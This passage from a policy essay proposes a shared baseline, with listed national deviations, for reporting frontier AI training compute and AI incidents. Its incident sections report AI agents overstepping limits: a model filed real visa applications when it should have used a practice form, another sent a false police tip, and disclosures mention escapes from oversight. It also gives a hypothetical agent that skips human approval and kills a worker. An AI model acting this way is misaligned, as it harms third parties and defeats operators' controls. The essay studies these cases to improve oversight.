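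Removing a line also removes its error. If the developer had overestimated the compute for synthetic data by 30 percent, its base figure would be too high, but Country A's figure would not change because the developer subtracts the same number it added. Errors in the other lines remain. The draft compares the upper end of the error range with the threshold, so the developer would have to show that the error on 8.2 × 10^25 was below about 22 percent to stay under 10^26.

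A deviation can also add compute. Suppose Country B counts the compute of parent models, and a developer distils the example model into a student model with a base figure of 4.3 × 10^25. Country B's deviation adds the 1.07 × 10^26 on line C6, which brings the student's figure in Country B to 1.5 × 10^26.

### What makes an incident reportable

Under the draft, a developer reports any event in which a model it trained or modified, released or not:

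1. took a significant action that nobody had instructed and that got past a control, or
2. contributed to one of the harms in the OECD's definition of an incident.

It also reports any unauthorised copy of a frontier model's parameters. Near misses go into a monthly list with one line each, because a full report on every one would overwhelm regulators.

The clause on uninstructed actions borrows from voluntary US government practices for incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer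 is affected. They also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

An episode Hoefer describes shows why the lack of harm shouldn't decide whether an incident counts. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. The draft covers this episode, but neither California's definition nor the European one clearly does.

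The federal definition leaves out events caused primarily by an adversary, such as someone who tricks the agent with a hidden instruction. The draft includes them because a developer often won't know within a few days whether somebody tricked the model. The suspected cause goes in a separate field.

The theft of model parameters is reportable before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify reporting before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Parameter theft can meet all three. Governments already accept this kind of trigger in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

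A broad trigger is no longer an unusual demand on developers. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI said in September it would disclose unauthorised actions and escapes from oversight at every stage from development to deployment, even if they harmed nobody. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that mandatory rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

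### When the deadline starts

The first report is due 72 hours after the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable event has happened. Those grounds can come from anyone who monitors the model for the developer, or from a credible outsider. Keeping track of outside reports should not be a new burden for most large developers, because signatories of the European Code already have to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give third parties a way to report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

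A reporting deadline doesn't make detection faster. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before anyone at the company knew. Under the draft, the 72 hours would have started in late September, and Anthropic might have met the deadline or missed it by a few days. The form asks for the dates of both the event and the first alert so that regulators can see how long detection took.

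### What governments may change

A government may change four things: which developers report, which kinds and severity of harm require a report, how long developers have to file it, and who receives it. The report's fields and the point from which the deadline is counted are the same everywhere.

| Point | Base | California's deviation | European deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | CA-1: above 10^26 | None for the presumption. EU-1 adds models that the Commission designates |
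| What is reportable | The full trigger | CA-2: only the four kinds of critical safety incident | EU-2: only serious incidents |
| Deadline | 72 hours | CA-3: 15 days | EU-3: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Each government names its own | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |

Deviations in how governments define severity would be easier to list, check and compare if governments used numbers instead of words like "serious". Gomez and colleagues cite the European rules for computer failures at financial firms, which include thresholds of 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

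The baseline has to leave the recipient of a report open because governments keep changing who receives reports. On 21 October the Council of the European Union agreed to replace the proposed single portal for cybersecurity reports with an entry point in each member state, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Parliament has yet to adopt a position. If the Council's version becomes law, the same form could go to any of 27 entry points.

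### One report for California and the European Union

None of the 2026 incidents clearly qualified under both laws, so the example has to be invented. On 1 March 2027, an AI agent that manages a warehouse near Rotterdam skips a step that requires human approval and restarts a conveyor while a technician is repairing it. The technician dies. The agent runs on a frontier model that is on sale in Europe. On 4 March the warehouse company tells the developer that the agent may have been responsible, and on 7 March the developer files this report:

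| Core field | Entry | California requires it | European Code requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | Shared incident number, first report, base version 1.0 | | |
| 2. Dates | Event 1 March, first alert 4 March, reasonable belief 4 March, conclusion pending | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Model | Name, version, released | | Yes |
| 4. Setting | Customer's use, not internal | Yes | |
| 5. What happened | Agent skipped an approval step and restarted a conveyor | Yes | Yes |
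| 6. Harm | One death, one event | | Yes |
| 7. Evidence and suspected cause | Customer's account; developer has preserved the logs but not finished reading them | | Yes |
| 8. Response | Agent suspended at all customers' sites; advises others to require manual restarts | | Yes |
| 9. Local clause | California: loss of control causing death. Europe: death | Yes | |
| 10. Recipients | Office of Emergency Services and AI Office, both on 7 March | | |

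The report meets both deadlines. Counting from 4 March, the deadline would be 14 March under the European Code and 19 March in California. If the developer hadn't suspended the agent and the agent could restart other conveyors, California's separate duty to warn an authority within 24 hours might also apply.

After the first report, the developer sends the same updates to both offices. Without the draft baseline, California might receive nothing after 7 March while the European office continued to receive updates, because only the Code requires them.

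The developer could write this report today, but neither office would have to accept it as sufficient. For the report to suffice, California's office would need to allow the form as its reporting channel, and the AI Office would need to agree that the Code's "awareness" begins with reasonable grounds. California's law also doesn't define loss of control. Field 9 requires the developer to state how it interprets the term, but doesn't settle the definition.

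### Rules for the register

1. Each government files a complete list of its deviations, or a statement that it has none. Until then the register shows its position as unknown.
2. Once a government has filed, the base applies wherever its list is silent.
3. Each deviation has a number, a reason, an expiry date no more than three years away, and its effect on a standard example.
4. No government may change the ten core fields, the starting point of the deadline or the division of compute into lines.
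5. Each version of the base has a number, and every report states which one the developer used.
6. One body keeps the register.
7. Changes to the base take effect everywhere on the same date, 1 January, after at least nine months' notice.

Rule 2 needs legal force, or governments will neglect it, as many have neglected their aviation notices. If a government forgets to list a difference, a developer who followed the base in good faith should have a defence against penalties. A legislature could grant that defence, but a regulator acting alone could only promise not to enforce the unlisted rule. In the American states, one agency's promise might not bind the attorney general.

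An expiry date can't repeal a law. If Country A excludes synthetic data by statute and its entry lapses at the end of 2030, the register would mark A-1 as "expired, still in force", and developers would continue to apply it. The date only forces officials to renew their reasons in public, which puts modest pressure on them but takes little effort.

A related scheme already uses version numbers. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of its voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles from the G7 group of large economies, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Companies update their reports each year, so a reader comparing a 2025 report with a 2027 one needs to know that the questions changed in between.

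The OECD could keep the register, since it already runs that framework and wrote the definition of an incident. Another candidate may emerge from the G7. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That board would evaluate models before release, which is a much larger and more contentious job than keeping a register. A register keeper needs only a small staff to publish entries, check that each one refers to a real line or clause, and ask governments to fix those that don't. It should have no power to reject a deviation, because governments would be less willing to file if it did.

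The single date conflicts with Casper and colleagues' proposal that officials revisit standards quarterly or every six months. The body could review the base that often and still change it only once a year. Legislatures won't all act by 1 January. A state that is late would list "still on version 1.0" as a deviation, which would be more informative to readers than an outdated statute with no such note.

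### What one regulator could do alone

Any regulator can publish a baseline without waiting for a treaty, list its own deviations from that baseline and ask developers to use the sheet. It could also draft unofficial entries for other governments from their published rules, marked as unconfirmed until those governments reply.

The European Commission is in the best position to start, because it is the only regulator that already receives compute figures. Its guidelines allow it to amend or withdraw them in light of enforcement experience or new technology, and it warns that its list of excluded compute may change. It could add the itemised sheet as its preferred format. A company could still send one total, but the Commission can request the breakdown, so refusing to itemise would gain the company little. Once developers kept itemised records for the Commission, they could calculate a figure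 for any other government in minutes.

US officials are still designing the federal process. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer recounts that it then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of a process for reporting them. He could adopt the ten core fields before any agency builds software around a different form.

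A third route is to use the clauses in state laws that accept equivalent federal rules. California's clause extends to guidance, according to the text at Counsel Stack, so a federal agency could publish the base as guidance and California could accept reports made under it. The October practices probably don't qualify as they stand. They concern agents that act without instructions, so they wouldn't cover a person stealing a model's parameters, and California might not find them "substantially equivalent" to its own law. The draft's trigger covers both uninstructed agents and human theft.

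Legislatures have the most freedom when they have no existing text to protect. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News, citing *The Guardian*) reports that Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach, including one to consider mandatory notice of AI incidents within fixed times. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator. An Australian law could adopt the baseline and list a handful of deviations. It should name a particular version, such as 1.0, because adopting "the latest version" would let a foreign body change Australian duties without a vote in Parliament.

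### The draft beside three other designs

The example run shows how the designs differ. Suppose the European Union counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while Country A doesn't count it and has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| | One identical rule | Minimum floor | Mutual recognition | Baseline with listed deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Country A receives (10^25 FLOP) | 10.7, if the rule counts synthetic data | 8.2 | 10.7, from the European report | 10.7 − 2.5 = 8.2 |
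| Is the model over A's threshold? | Yes | No | Yes on the accepted report, no under A's own law | No, because of A-1 |
| Can A explain the European figure? | There is no difference to explain | No | No | Yes |
| Who has to agree first? | Everyone | Everyone, on the minimum | The governments that accept each other's reports | Nobody |
| Main cost | A mistake applies everywhere | Differences stay hidden | Accepted figures may not fit local law | Somebody must maintain the register |

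One identical rule would be best for developers and for anyone who compares figures, if governments could agree on it and keep it up to date. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have imposed such a rule on incident reporting across the American states. A critic pointed out in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post on the LessWrong forum, that the bill didn't tie its ban on state rules to the new federal duties. If a court struck down some of those duties, the ban could survive with nothing enforced in their place. A register can't fail this way, because each government keeps its own law.

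A floor suits governments that mainly want to protect their right to set stricter rules, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know why two totals differ. Country A couldn't use a floor that counted any synthetic data, because its own rule would fall below it.

Mutual recognition is the easiest option to start. It works well for incident reports between New York and California because their definitions of an incident match. It would work badly for compute because accepting another jurisdiction's report could place a model under duties that the local legislature never intended.

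The draft borrows from these designs. Its core fields are the same in every jurisdiction, which would make it much safer for governments to recognise each other's reports. The draft helps most with compute, because a developer can divide compute into lines and add them up. For incidents, the register mostly saves people from reading statutes, because no calculation can convert an event that California doesn't cover into one that it does.

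### Would it settle for the weakest definition?

This draft starts with a broad baseline. It counts compute much as the Commission does, and its incident trigger is wider than any law in force. Critics could expect a shared baseline to be narrow, since governments tend to agree on whatever the least willing among them will accept. Here, Country A can adopt a weaker rule, but only by publicly subtracting 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the baseline count.

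Changes to the base could still wear it down, one exclusion at a time. If ten countries listed the same exclusion as A-1, they would have a good argument for removing synthetic data from the base itself, and other exclusions could follow. The draft should therefore keep any line removed from the total on the sheet, as it does with parent models, so that a government can still add it back. Incident reporting has no equally simple safeguard, because if nobody has to file a report, there is no line to keep.

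### Is it too early to standardise?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Any list of compute thresholds will need revision because training methods are changing quickly. The voluntary Hiroshima framework attracted only 25 company reports in its first year, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, so there may be little demand for another international form.

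Perset and colleagues argue the reverse, that aligning reporting rules after countries have built separate systems would be costly and inefficient. Events in 2026 favour their view. Participants at a NIST workshop in May, which drew more than 400 people, discussed common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small voluntary pilot in which countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share. He was addressing leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. That pilot could use the draft's ten fields, and a year of reports would show which of them developers can't fill in.

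The objection is right for some harms. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind has no starting date and no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies monitor such harms continuously and alert regulators when the rate changes abnormally, but they say the companies first need shared categories. Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. A first version of the baseline should leave these harms out and name them as a gap.

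### Would it expose secrets?

An itemised sheet reveals more than a total does. The example run used about a third as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and a rival would like to know that ratio. Casper and colleagues favour itemised reports but acknowledge the security risk of sharing sensitive information with regulators.

Governments could limit the exposure by asking only for the lines their deviations affect. Country A would receive 10.7 and 2.5, enough to calculate 8.2 but not to work out how the developer divided the rest. Inspectors could read the full sheet at the developer's offices. The public register would contain only rules, not any company's figures. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, though it may pass them to the federal government.

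Legal liability is a harder problem for incident reports. Hoefer observes that a candid report can establish what a company knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety engineer. The draft adds to the problem by asking for the dates of the first alert and the first reasonable belief. Without some protection, companies would have good reason to have their lawyers write field 5 defensively. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. A narrow one might bar the use of a prompt first report as evidence of fault, while leaving the underlying logs available to a court.

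### Would it make deviation respectable?

A published list might encourage governments to depart from the base, because officials could point to other countries' entries and ask for their own. A numbered entry also looks more legitimate than a gap in a statute. Public criticism doesn't always prevent such departures. The European Union kept its exemption from the Basel bank rules after receiving a poor grade.

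Governments already depart from one another's definitions without a register, and listing those departures makes few of them more likely. The worry that a register would encourage departures is stronger for new laws, whose drafters might otherwise have copied an existing text whole, as Illinois largely did with California's. For these drafters, having to give a reason and an expiry date adds some work to each departure, and allowing changes on only four points rules out most of the small rewordings that cause trouble later. A government could still write its own definition of an incident and stay out of the register, which would then list its position as unknown.
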